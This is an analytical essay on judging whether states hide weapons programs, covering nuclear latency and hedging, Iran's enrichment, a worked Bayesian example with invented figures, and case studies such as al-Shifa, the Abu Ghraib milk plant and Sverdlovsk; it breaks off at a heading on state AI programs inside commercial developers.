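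An insider's statement that a program has ended is the hardest kind to confirm, because inspectors can't directly observe that something is absent. Confirming Kamel's claim required records of what Iraq had destroyed, the people who had done the work, and sites where inspectors could take samples. Iraq had carried out the destruction in secret, so it had little evidence to offer when it later wanted inspectors to believe it.

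## Telling a hidden program from an option kept ready

An insider can expose a secret decision to build a weapon, but a state that keeps a weapons option ready may not have made that decision. Its plants can be open, legal and under inspection, and everything its officials tell visitors can be true. The Soviet conversion plants had military sections to hide, but an enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel needs none, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium to weapons grade.

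The NPT deliberately leaves room for states to keep a weapons option ready. In *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, a 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Levite and Dalton explain that many governments gave up nuclear weapons only because they could keep a way back to them in an emergency. The treaty does not define where the manufacture of a weapon begins. The IAEA checks whether a state has declared its nuclear material and activities correctly and completely. Warhead design, missiles and war plans fall outside its routine mandate unless the UN Security Council widens it for a particular country. A state can even use the inspectors' reports to advertise how much material it has.

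### Capability and intention

Writers use the word "latency" in two senses. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts a country as latent if it runs at least one plant that can enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel, whatever its reasons. Levite and Dalton reserve the word for countries that acquired such abilities as a by-product of other work and have no plan to use them for weapons. The first sense is easier to apply, because an analyst can look for a plant without knowing the country's intentions.

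Hedging requires intent. The idea comes mostly from *Never Say Never Again*, an article Levite wrote at about the time he became a senior official at Israel's atomic energy commission. He defined hedging as a national strategy of keeping, or at least appearing to keep, a workable option to acquire nuclear weapons with the country's own technical means within several weeks to a few years. A government can therefore get some of the benefit by hinting at abilities it lacks, and an analyst may find less capability than officials implied.

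The nuclear threshold is the most advanced form of hedging. Levite and Dalton define a threshold state as one that could have a first explosive device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it. They consider a state past the threshold once it has made the fissile cores and the other components, even if it stores the parts separately, as Pakistan reportedly did in the early 1990s.

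Most public estimates of how close a country is to a nuclear weapon use "breakout time", the time it would take to produce enough material for one weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA sets that amount at 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. Material is easier to count than engineering skill, but breakout time leaves out the time needed to build a device. Even insiders can misjudge how long that takes. Iraqi scientists promised Saddam Hussein a pace of progress that was not technically feasible.

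### Thirty-one countries

Older counts of countries able to build a bomb ranged from 34 to 69. Some researchers scored countries on general indicators such as steel production and the number of chemical engineers. On one such index, Colombia, Peru, Thailand and Venezuela had the highest possible score in 2001, although none of them could make fissile material. Sagan (2010) objected to claims based on such counts, including a Greenpeace statement that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months.

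Fuhrmann and Tkach counted plants instead. For each of the 69 countries that had built a research reactor, they searched trade journals, IAEA data and other open sources for enrichment and reprocessing plants. They included a plant only if two independent sources confirmed it, and ruled a country out only if five sources indicated that it had never pursued one. That eliminated 38 countries. The other 31 had 241 plants between 1939 and 2012, including some that never operated. Another version of the data, Fuhrmann's *Nuclear Latency Dataset*, lists 253.

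- Ten of the 31 countries went on to build nuclear weapons.
- Twenty-two built at least one plant with a military purpose.
- Twenty-one built at least one plant in secret.
- About half of the plants were under international safeguards at the end of 2012.

About a third of the countries with such a plant built a bomb. The proportion falls to about a fifth (5 of 26) without the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which the NPT recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. Most countries that could produce the material did not build a bomb. But these proportions are only a rough guide to any single case, because 40 percent of the plants were laboratories, and a country with one small laboratory counts the same as Japan.

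Analysts can learn more from secrecy. Fuhrmann and Tkach write that all the states that built a plant in secret arguably had a dedicated weapons program, while purely civilian plants tended to be public from the beginning, though they note that historians still debate how much some of these states wanted the bomb. Observers are also more likely to conclude that a state had a weapons program if they discover a secret plant, so the two findings are not fully independent. At least 11 of the 21 countries with secret plants never acquired a weapon. Secrecy is therefore better evidence of what a government wanted at the time than of what it would eventually do.

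### Why a state might stop short

Narang's distinction between hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit comes with a prediction about which one a state will choose. Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, a review of Narang's book, sets it out as a sequence of questions:

1. Does the state face an acute security threat? If not, it develops the technology and leaves the matter open, which Narang calls technical hedging. MIT gives Argentina and Brazil as examples.
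2. If it does, has a great power formally promised to protect it? If so, it prepares to build weapons should the promise fail. This is insurance hedging, and Japan is the main example.
3. If it has no such promise, do its leaders and parties agree on building a weapon? If not, it stays just short of the decision, as Sweden and Switzerland did until the late 1960s. Narang calls this hard hedging.

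Only a state with that agreement goes on to build. A very powerful state can sprint openly. A weaker one needs a patron with reasons to tolerate the program, as Pakistan had in the United States after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, or it has to hide. Narang found that ten states had tried to build a bomb in secret and only South Africa had succeeded, according to Tobias Switzer's review in a US military journal. Narang's count cannot include attempts that were never discovered.

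Switzer doubts the scheme, which starts with a state that already wants weapons, usually because it feels threatened, and then asks whether that state is under threat. He also thinks a signed guarantee matters less than whether the protected state believes in it. He calls the theory a heuristic, and it is a useful one for Iran. Iran faced serious threats and had no great-power guarantee, so under Narang's scheme only domestic agreement separated hard hedging from hiding. Such agreement is very hard for outsiders to observe, and Narang concedes that he has no general theory of how it forms.

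### Japan and South Korea

Japan has been able to separate plutonium since the 1970s. In 1988 the United States consented to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing program, which is open and under safeguards. Levite and Dalton think Japan could probably develop nuclear weapons within months, but they find little public evidence that it has active plans to.

Accounts differ on whether Japan is hedging. One participant in a 2014 workshop, summarized in Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency*, said that Japan had never decided to develop weapons and had wanted the technology for industry and prestige. But Satoshi Morimoto used the phrase "latent deterrent" while he was defense minister. Shaw reports Narang's finding that Japanese leaders of all parties hint at acquiring nuclear weapons whenever the country's security worsens, and that the United States responds each time by reaffirming its commitment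 to protect Japan. Both accounts could be right, because a program that began for industrial reasons can later become useful in diplomacy. Inspectors would not see this change in the plants, but it would show up in speeches and in talks with the United States.

Domestic politics also limits how far Japan could go. When the prime minister announced in 2025 that her government would reassess the country's long-standing principles against nuclear weapons, she met opposition at home.

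South Korea lacks the equipment for the weapons option that some of its politicians now call for. *Nuclear Newcomers Club*, from the Russian research institute PIR Center, notes that the country has no uranium mines, enrichment plants or reprocessing plants. President Lee Jae-myung told President Trump that it has no plans to develop nuclear weapons. Yet by July 2026, Levite and Dalton report, many South Korean politicians and some former officials were urging the country to acquire "nuclear latency", by which they explicitly meant the ability to develop weapons. Washington had not given South Korea the kind of permission it gave Japan, and in the 1970s it had threatened to withdraw its protection if the South Koreans persisted with a weapons effort.

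If South Korea builds an enrichment plant, analysts will have a public record of politicians asking for it as a weapons option. Those politicians may not want the same thing as the government or the plant's managers. South Korea also has an ordinary commercial reason to build one. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, points out that Russia has more than 40 percent of the world's enrichment capacity and that the United States will ban imports of Russian enriched uranium from 2028. Countries are therefore considering their own plants as a hedge against a fuel shortage. A South Korean plant could serve as that hedge or as a weapons option, and its design might not show which purpose it was built for.

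### Iran from 2003 to 2026

The inspections that followed the exposure of Natanz in 2002 established that Iran had concealed enrichment work, but not why. The IAEA gave a partial answer only in December 2015, when it concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and had done some such work afterwards. The agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009, and judged that it had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills.

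If that is right, Iran moved from an active program to an option kept ready. The Washington Institute uses the term "nuclear reversal" for when a state halts part of its effort to get the bomb and settles for hedging, at least for a while.

In a report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA concluded that three sites in Iran where it had been investigating undeclared nuclear material had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that ran until the early 2000s. One was Lavisan-Shian, the Defense Ministry site that Iran had bulldozed. The agency reported no credible indications that such a program was continuing.

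Iran's open program had meanwhile grown far beyond any declared need. Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent, and Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, noted that no other country without nuclear weapons was doing so. Most of the work of enrichment is done by that stage, because most of the uranium-238 has been removed. Natural uranium contains about 140 kilograms of uranium-238 for each kilogram of uranium-235. That falls to about 0.7 kilograms at 60 percent enrichment and about 0.1 at 90 percent, the usual minimum for weapon-grade uranium according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

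The IAEA reported in May 2025 that Iran had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. This stock contains about 245 kilograms of uranium-235, nearly ten times the IAEA's figure for one weapon. Levite and Dalton see no plausible civilian purpose for such a stock, which is enough to reject the idea that Iran's program was wholly civilian. But the stock does not distinguish between the other two hypotheses, because a state about to build weapons would want this material, and so would one that wanted to frighten its enemies or trade the material away in a negotiation.

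Iran also accumulated it in front of inspectors, and Iranian officials talked about it. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organization, compared a weapon to a car and said that Iran had made the engine and the gearbox. A few months later Dalton and Levite (2024), in *Iran's Nuclear Threshold Challenge*, described Iranian officials as already acting and speaking as if the country had a threshold capability. Such talk makes more sense from a government that wants credit for its restraint than from one hiding a bomb program. But openly keeping the option could also have been cover for a secret decision to build a weapon, so the boasting is only moderate evidence for hedging.

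Governments disagreed about whether Iran had made that decision. In March 2025 the US director of national intelligence told senators that her agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Israel, according to Levite and Dalton, apparently concluded that Iran was moving beyond the threshold it had reached a few years earlier. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States joined later that month, and both countries began broader attacks in February 2026.

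The bombing also made the question harder to answer. In November 2025 the IAEA reported that it had not had access to Iran's enriched uranium for five months. Levite and Dalton wrote that, as of July 2026, Iranian officials professed to want to keep their nuclear gains and go no further. They did not predict whether Iran would stay at the threshold, build weapons or retreat. North Korea has nuclear weapons and nobody has bombed it, so the attacks had given Iran's leaders a new argument for building one.

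### Whether the option itself deters

A state might stay at the threshold indefinitely if being able to build a bomb were nearly as useful as having one. Fuhrmann and Tkach describe two ways this ability could deter an attack. In a long war, the attacker might face a nuclear weapon before the fighting ended. Even after a short war, the victim might decide it needed an arsenal, which would leave the attacker worse off.

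They tested the idea on pairs of countries from 1945 to 2000, measuring how often one country started a dispute with the other that involved military threats, displays or force. A target with an enrichment or reprocessing plant but no weapons was nearly 40 percent less likely to face such a dispute than one without a plant, with the other variables held at their averages. The relationship persisted when they accounted for active bomb programs. They call the evidence preliminary and do not claim to have shown cause. In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024), a former American nonproliferation official, accepts that countries on the brink of a weapon appear to gain some deterrent capacity, but he finds the concept "slippery".

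Keeping the option ready may also help a state win concessions from friendly countries. Sweden explored nuclear weapons in the 1950s and obtained American civil nuclear cooperation and a tacit promise of protection. Italy drew Washington's attention to a joint weapons project with France and Germany, and later gained a part in NATO's nuclear sharing. Levite and Dalton attribute both outcomes to leverage, although the United States had other Cold War reasons to support these countries. Mattiacci, Mehta and Whitlark (2022) found in *Atomic Ambiguity* that openly known laboratory-scale plants were associated with American offers of cooperation. They attribute this to uncertainty about the owners' intentions.

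The attacks on Iran are the clearest evidence against the deterrence argument. Israel had also bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007 to stop either country from getting as far as Iran did. The statistical result covers none of the attacks since 2000. It is also an average that includes countries like the Netherlands, whose enrichment plants gave few governments a reason to threaten it. The result is therefore weak evidence about a hostile state with a stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent.

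Still, Israel did not attack until well after Iran had crossed the red line that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly set in 2012, which was enrichment beyond 20 percent. Israel may have waited partly because it feared pushing Iran into building a bomb, and partly because it doubted that bombing would achieve more than a delay. These reasons are hard to separate, because the main danger of a mere delay was that Iran would resume its work with more determination.

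A better argument against large benefits is that few states have stayed at the threshold. Levite and Dalton count about thirty that explored nuclear weapons between the 1950s and the 1980s. Most gave up or accepted an ally's protection, and several built a bomb. A threshold capability is expensive to maintain and can bring sanctions and sabotage. Leaders may still believe that it deters adversaries, which would give them a reason to display it whether or not they intend to build a weapon.

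### Signs and how well they have worked

Analysts have often overestimated states' desire for nuclear weapons. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates and academic studies attributed this desire to states that had little or none, partly because the analysts did not seriously consider other motives. American analysts made the opposite error when they left Dimona's separation plant out of their estimates. The signs below have helped in some cases, but each has also misled analysts or come too late.

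| Sign | Where it pointed the right way | Where it misled or fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon-design work | Iran before 2003 | the IAEA's conclusion came 12 years later |
| Preparations for a nuclear test | South Africa, whose test site foreign governments found in 1977 | Brazil dug two shafts and never used them |
| Military control of plants | all ten countries that built weapons | at least 12 others had military plants and no arsenal |
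| Secret plants or undeclared material | Iran's tests at Kalaye Electric | at least 11 countries with secret plants never built a weapon |
| Enrichment beyond civilian need | Iran at 60 percent | cannot separate an option from a decision |
| Leaders' statements | Taiwanese officials, who wanted a threshold capability | leaders also deceive outsiders and colleagues |

Weapon-design work is the most specific sign, because making reactor fuel does not require it. It is also easy to miss, since calculations and small experiments leave few traces. Pilat's workshop described weapons engineering as an indicator of intent with "low visibility and high ambiguity". Finding such work is good evidence against a wholly civilian program, but it does not clearly distinguish a hidden weapons program from an option kept ready, because a threshold state, on Levite and Dalton's definition, will also have done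 some of it.

Even a nuclear test doesn't prove that a country has an arsenal. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, but Levite and Dalton date its decision to begin manufacturing weapons to the late 1980s or early 1990s, more than a decade later.

Military control is a weak sign of a weapons program, partly because researchers define it broadly. Fuhrmann and Tkach count a plant as military if the armed forces took part in building or running it. Brazil's navy runs an enrichment plant intended to fuel both civilian reactors and a nuclear-powered submarine, and the submarine fuel would be outside the IAEA's inspections. A participant at the 2014 workshop objected that military management does not necessarily mean a program has a military purpose.

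Undeclared material has been the most useful sign in practice, as at Kalaye Electric, and it matters most when it appears alongside the other signs. At Lavisan-Shian, undeclared material and weapons-related work turned up at a Defense Ministry site, a combination much harder to explain than any one of the three alone. But the program this revealed dated from the early 2000s. Old evidence can show that a government once wanted a weapon and can make its present assurances less believable, but it cannot show whether the government has started again.

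Levite and Dalton suggest combining such signs by adding three questions to the IAEA's two, which are whether a declaration is correct and whether it is complete. The first, compatibility, is whether the scale and sequence of each activity suit its stated purpose. The second, cohesion, is whether separate activities fit together into a known route to a weapon, as the steel mill and the shell-making equipment did at Rabta. This is the test a program is least likely to fail by accident. The third, consistency, is whether the program has the normal features of a peaceful one, such as arrangements for safety, security and legal liability.

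Manufacturing cores and components would show that a state has a hidden weapons program and is not just keeping the option ready. This work could be done in workshops much smaller than an enrichment plant, and might take only months after a secret decision. To detect it at that stage, an analyst would need a source inside the program or a discrepancy in the nuclear material that inspectors could still measure.

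## Judging how likely a hidden program is

Analysts rarely have a source inside the program or a measurable gap in the nuclear material. They usually have several weaker signs, such as guard towers, an odd purchase and an asylum seeker's story. They can use probability theory to combine these signs and judge how likely a hidden program is. The result is never precise, because nobody knows the true numbers, but the method makes them estimate how often an honest institution would show the same signs.

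### A worked example

In this example, an analyst assesses a state pharmaceutical plant. All the percentages are invented. The analyst starts with a prior probability for each of the three hypotheses, which is how likely it is for a plant of this kind in this country, before anyone looks at the plant itself. For each sign, the analyst then estimates how likely it would be to appear under each hypothesis, multiplies each hypothesis's current probability by its estimate, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent.

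| | Wholly civilian | Option kept ready | Active program |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prior probability** | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Chance of heavy guarding | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| **Probability after the guarding** | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| Chance that an insider says the plant makes weapons | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| **Probability after the insider's claim** | 37% | 14% | 49% |
| Chance that a supplier reports an order far too big for the plant | 5% | 30% | 50% |
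| **Probability after the supplier's report** | 6% | 14% | 80% |

Multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by the chance of guarding under that hypothesis gives 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.180 for a civilian plant, 0.07 × 0.50 = 0.035 for an option and 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.024 for a program. These add up to 0.239, so the probability that the plant is civilian, given the guarding, is 0.180 / 0.239, or about 75 percent. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a sign under one hypothesis divided by its chance under another. Guarding is four times as likely at an active program as at a civilian plant, so it multiplies the odds of a program against a civilian plant by four. The insider's claim and the supplier's report each multiply those odds by ten.

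The result depends heavily on the prior. If the analyst had started with 99 percent for a civilian plant, 0.7 percent for an option and 0.3 percent for a program, the same signs would have raised the probability of a program to 50 percent instead of 80.

The share of past suspicions that were later confirmed can help set the prior. In April 1988 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) listed sixteen Iraqi sites as possibly connected with biological weapons. By March 1991 it regarded four as confirmed, still suspected one and had dropped the others, according to DIA's *Biological Warfare (BW) Association of Abu Ghurayb "Infant Formula" Plant* (1991). So DIA confirmed only a quarter of the sites it had suspected, even in a country that did have a program.

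Now suppose that the report of the oversized order came from the same insider, through a second intelligence service, instead of from the supplier. The analyst would then have received the report whether or not the plant had ordered anything, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the probabilities the analyst had after the insider's claim. The chance of an active program is 49 percent instead of 80, and the chance that the plant is wholly civilian is 37 percent instead of 6.

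Often the analyst can't tell whether two reports share a source. If there is an even chance that they do, the likelihood of the second report is halfway between 100 percent and the figure in the table: 52.5 percent for a civilian plant, 65 for an option and 75 for a program. The second report then raises the probability of a program only from 49 to 56 percent, so it adds little until someone has traced where it came from.

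### Al-Shifa

On 20 August 1998, US cruise missiles destroyed the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two US embassies in East Africa. The CIA had reported that soil from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical from which the nerve agent VX can be made. Two days before the embassy bombings, the White House counterterrorism staff had written that Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, "almost certainly has access to VX produced at a plant in Sudan". Senior State Department officials believed they had independently received a similar assessment. The 9/11 Commission concluded that both groups were probably relying on the same report.

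The soil sample was the best evidence the government had, but it came from one operative and only one laboratory tested it. Human Rights Watch (1998) pointed out that it showed only that EMPTA had been present months before the attack. The sample could not show who had made the chemical or where.

Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, describes tests that the factory's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned on samples from the ruins. European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor EMPA, the compound it first breaks down into. One laboratory added EMPTA to Sudanese soil and recovered less than 2 percent after five days. EMPA should last much longer, perhaps for years, as a similar residue of the nerve agent sarin did in a Kurdish village in Iraq. Idris had an obvious interest in the result, and his samples may not have come from the spot where the CIA's operative had dug. Still, a plant that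 made EMPTA regularly would probably have left some EMPA behind. The laboratory that tested the American sample found EMPTA a month after collection, so either the soil had held a great deal of it or something had preserved it on the way.

The claims about ownership were weaker. A senior intelligence official told reporters that bin Laden had given money to Sudan's military-industrial complex and that the factory was believed to be part of it. He also said the United States had seen no commercial products from the factory. The Independent reported that the military-industrial complex did not own the factory. Two former National Security Council staff members, who defended the strike in The New York Review of Books, acknowledge that the CIA knew the factory made medicines but that this information never reached cabinet officials or Samuel Berger, the national security adviser.

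The people choosing the target therefore could not compare the site with its declared purpose, because they did not know that this purpose was at least partly true. Sampling failed too, because a conclusion about production rested on one sample. Mary McCarthy, the White House official responsible for intelligence programs, had told Berger that "we will need much better intelligence on this facility" before seriously considering any options.

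The two defenders still think the factory was a legitimate target. They cite the CIA's finding that EMPTA had no commercial use, and the court testimony of Jamal al-Fadl, a former al-Qaeda member, who had heard that people were trying to make chemical weapons at Hilat Koko, a few miles away. According to the Los Angeles Times (1998), UN inspectors also suspected a smaller, more heavily guarded site elsewhere in Khartoum. The evidence about these other sites makes it more likely that Sudan had some chemical weapons work, but adds little to the case against al-Shifa. The 9/11 Commission reported that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, though President Clinton and his senior aides told it they had been right. An American court dismissed the owner's lawsuit on grounds of immunity, which protected the judgment behind the strike "whether inaccurate or not", as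 quoted in the International Crimes Database's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company et al. v. United States of America*.

### The infant formula plant at Abu Ghraib

In January 1991, American aircraft bombed a plant at Abu Ghraib, outside Baghdad. Iraq said it made baby milk. General Colin Powell, then the most senior US military officer, said it was a biological weapons facility and "of that we are sure". Two weeks later, an internal Defense Intelligence Agency paper described the plant as suspect but "not a confirmed BW [biological warfare] plant".

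DIA gave four reasons for its suspicion: tight security, suitable equipment, reports that the plant had never made infant formula, and camouflage. Its two papers listed different equipment. The February paper listed fifteen fermenters and high-efficiency air filters, which would have been hard to explain in a milk plant. The March paper listed laboratories, five 27,000-liter processing tanks, and machinery for drying, packaging and cold storage, all of which a factory needs to turn milk into powder.

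The camouflage also proved little. Iraq put it up in December 1990, when war was close. DIA made a fair point that an innocent owner would have made the plant look obviously civilian, but a government expecting air raids might hide any kind of factory. The guard towers were strange for a commercial milk plant, but to interpret them the analyst needed to know how Iraq guarded its other state factories. DIA's March paper compares the plant's security only with that of sites DIA regarded as confirmed weapons plants.

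This leaves the claim that the plant never made formula, the only one of the four that would seriously contradict its declared purpose. AlterNet's *A Tragic Lesson in U.S. Gulf War Propaganda* (2003), an opinion article highly critical of the US government, collects testimony against this claim. Michel Wery, the plant's contractor, said it had made baby milk when it started up. Two dairy technicians from New Zealand, who had been inside at least four times to help with repairs, told the *Washington Post* it was canning milk powder in May 1990. DIA knew foreign crews maintained the plant, so it could have asked them. A businessman who knew the plant well told American diplomats in 1992 that it had been genuine.

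Comparing the site with its declared purpose failed here because DIA assumed the purpose was false and then read ordinary dairy equipment as suspicious. In March 1991 it conceded that Iraq had never made biological agents at the plant, but maintained that the plant had a "back-up function". That changed its claim from an active program to an option kept ready, which is much harder to disprove. UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history of the program, has chapters on six sites, none of them on the infant formula plant. The coalition did not bomb Al Hakam, Iraq's main production plant, because it had not identified the site, according to the United Nations (2005).

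The Herald-Standard's *UN weapons inspectors revisit baby milk factory* reports that American aircraft bombed the plant again in 1998, after the war, and that the two governments still disagreed about it when inspectors returned.

### Iraq in 2002

Iraq had hidden its biological weapons program from inspectors for nearly five years after the Gulf War, so American analysts in 2002 had good reason to start with a high prior that it had a hidden program. But the agencies moved from suspicion to "high confidence" largely because of claims by a source known as Curveball, and the first step that failed was checking whether he had access to what he described.

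Inspectors returned to Iraq that November. The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 inspections by UNMOVIC and 237 by the IAEA. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* reports that the inspectors found some evidence of undeclared activities. They held only 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested with Iraqi scientists.

Finding no stockpile in this many inspections should have lowered the estimate, by an amount that depends on how easily Iraq could have hidden one. Suppose an analyst began at 80 percent and gave a real program a 60 percent chance of going undetected through all the inspections. Finding nothing would lower the estimate to 71 percent. If a real program had only a 20 percent chance of going undetected, the estimate would fall to 44 percent. These figures are illustrative too, but any reasonable figures would lower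 the estimate.

Iraq's evasive behavior had also looked like a sign of weapons. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, a comparison of three countries' intelligence assessments, reports that Iraq deliberately obscured the facts to deter Iran, and that this most likely influenced the American estimates. A government may obstruct inspectors because it has weapons or because it is bluffing. The analysts had probably underestimated how likely Iraq was to behave this way if it had no weapons.

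### Sverdlovsk and the meat

Scientists outside government made the opposite error over the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 68 people in 1979. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident that October. The CIA first said there was too little evidence to blame stored weapons. According to the National Security Archive, analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the military compound. By 1980 a CIA memorandum called the evidence for a weapons accident "circumstantial" but "compelling". Moscow said that people had caught anthrax by eating infected meat.

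The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine the evidence. He had several reasons to doubt the agency's account. The intelligence reports came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The US government had also accused Soviet allies of using toxins in Southeast Asia, a charge Meselson helped to discredit. In 1988 Soviet scientists brought autopsy data to meetings in the United States, and he called their explanation "completely plausible".

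People went on dying for nearly two months, which seemed to favor the contaminated-meat explanation because doctors thought that inhaled anthrax killed within days. American analysts proposed that some people had inhaled spores and that those who died later had eaten meat from contaminated cattle. Researchers later rediscovered studies from the 1950s showing that inhaled anthrax could take weeks to cause symptoms. The long series of deaths was therefore consistent with a leak, and both sides had misjudged how likely a leak was to produce it.

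Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief in 1979, told President Bush in February 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk that June and again in August 1993. Autopsy slides showed the damage that inhaled anthrax causes in the chest. The team plotted where the victims had been and found that nearly all were within a narrow strip running southeast from the compound, along the path of the wind. Infected meat would have been very unlikely to produce that pattern. Meselson published the findings, which reversed his earlier view, in *Science* in November 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak.

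The research settled where the spores had come from but not how much anthrax had escaped. Meselson's team estimated that it was no more than a gram, an amount a defensive laboratory could have held. American intelligence analysts thought it must have been pounds. Ken Alibek said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale, and later accounts from the Soviet program blamed the release on a filter that maintenance workers had failed to replace. In 1998 a Russian general was still denying that the compound was responsible.

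### How long programs stay hidden

The dates below come mostly from cases described earlier. "Suspicion" means the first specific suspicion recorded outside the country that a program had a weapons purpose or, for Iran, that it involved secret enrichment work. Intelligence services may have had earlier suspicions that remain classified.

| Case | Start | First suspicion | Confirmation | What confirmed it | Years to suspicion | Years to confirmation |
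|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological program after the founding of Biopreparat | 1974 | 1979 | 1992 | Yeltsin's admission, after Pasechnik's defection | 5 | 18 |
| Dimona | 1957 | 1960 | 1986 | Vanunu's photographs | 3 | 29 |
| Rabta | early 1980s | by 1988 | 2003 | Libya's decision to give up chemical weapons | up to 8 | about 20 |
| Iran's centrifuge program | 1985 | 2002 | 2003 | inspections, samples and Iran's admission | 17 | 18 |
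| Al Hakam | 1988 | by 1995 | 1995 | import records and Iraq's admission | up to 7 | 7 |
| Al Dawrah | 1990 | none before the admission | 1995 | Iraq's admission | 5 | 5 |

The median time to confirmation is 18 years. The two Iraqi cases are the shortest, but Iraq had lost a war and was under sanctions, and the inspectors had unusual powers. Libya's and Israel's programs look longer partly because public confirmation came so late. American officials had openly accused Libya fifteen years before it gave up its weapons. The length also depends on the start date chosen. Iran's program stayed secret for only four years if counted from its first known uranium tests in 1999.

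All six programs are in the table because somebody exposed them. Suppose ten programs began twenty years ago and each had a 5 percent chance of exposure every year. By now about six would have been exposed, after about nine years on average. An analyst who knew only those six would conclude that secrets last about nine years, although the true average is twenty. The calculation would leave out programs that ended quietly or that no one has found yet.

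Selection also distorts the likelihoods. If guards attract attention, guarded programs get exposed more often, and guarding will look more typical of hidden programs than it is. The known false alarms are also a selected sample. The public knows about al-Shifa and the milk plant because the United States bombed them. Nobody outside government can easily study the suspicions that analysts dropped, so the proportion of suspicions that turn out to be right is unknown.

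### How accurate past estimates have been

The United States has both underestimated and overestimated foreign nuclear programs. After the Second World War, its intelligence agencies thought 1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Koch, in *Weapons grade*, reports that the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo saw the failure to find weapons in Iraq as part of a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on American estimates, finds that they overestimated some countries' progress and underestimated others'.

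*Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina and found less bias. The analysts did not habitually inflate the risk unless they expected an arms race. Knowing more about a government's intentions did not necessarily make their estimates more accurate.

British intelligence made errors in both directions about India. In 1965 the Joint Intelligence Committee overstated India's speed, saying it could build a weapon 12 to 18 months after deciding to. In 1969 the committee thought it unlikely that India would start a weapons program within five years unless it expected a large conflict with China, and promised six months' warning of an atmospheric test. India exploded a device underground in May 1974 without that warning. The committee had said that India could prepare a mere demonstration at short notice, so it was not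 entirely wrong, but its estimate would probably have reassured a minister.

The same study found that a country's attitude to nonproliferation agreements gives useful clues about its intentions. India and Argentina were both hostile to those agreements, so this finding is little help in judging a government that signs a treaty and cheats, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention and Iran did with the NPT.

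### When to act

Whether a 49 percent chance of a hidden program justifies action depends on the action and on how much harm each mistake would do. Let F be the harm from acting against an innocent institution and M the harm from leaving a real program alone. If acting would certainly stop the program, it is worthwhile when the probability of a program is greater than F ÷ (F + M). The threshold is 50 percent if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 10 percent if missing a program is nine times as harmful as acting against an innocent institution.

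Berger reasoned this way about al-Shifa. He told the 9/11 Commission that he had thought about what would happen if the United States spared the factory and nerve gas was used in the New York subway two weeks later. When the possible harm is that great, even a small probability can seem enough to justify a strike. But the calculation assumes that the strike would prevent the attack. The reports about Hilat Koko raised a real concern that the nerve agent might be stored or made elsewhere. If the strike therefore had only a 20 percent chance of preventing the attack, the threshold in the second case would rise from 10 to 36 percent.

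The harm from a false alarm is also easy to underestimate. According to CIA's *Watching the Bear*, analysts of the Soviet Union leaned towards the worst case because they believed that an underestimate could bring disaster and defeat, while an overestimate would bring only "over insurance". They rarely considered that Soviet behavior might be partly a reaction to American actions. The strike on al-Shifa killed one person and injured eleven workers, and Human Rights Watch judged it a setback to American efforts to win allied support against Sudan's government.

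Less harmful actions can have much lower thresholds. A request for records, a second soil sample or a visit does little harm to an innocent factory, so a probability of 10 percent may be enough. Bombing needs a much higher probability, and only the probability of an active program should count, since an attack could persuade a government that was only keeping the option of a program to start one. Sometimes officials have to decide before they can learn more, as may have seemed true after the embassy bombings. Otherwise the analyst can often recommend the action that would best distinguish the remaining hypotheses, and wait for the result.

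A false alarm can also make it harder to act on the next real warning. The 9/11 Commission thought that the weak evidence about al-Shifa, the failure of the strikes to kill bin Laden and the partisan criticism that followed had probably affected later decisions about using force against him. Berger told the commission that he had not felt constrained.

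## Whether a state could run a secret AI program inside a commercial developer

As of late November 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed that a state had run a secret AI program inside a commercial developer, so an analyst who suspects a company of hosting one cannot use past cases to estimate how likely that is. Many of these companies do military work, and governments announce much of it, so the analyst needs to know what is already public before deciding that something is hidden.

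### What governments do openly

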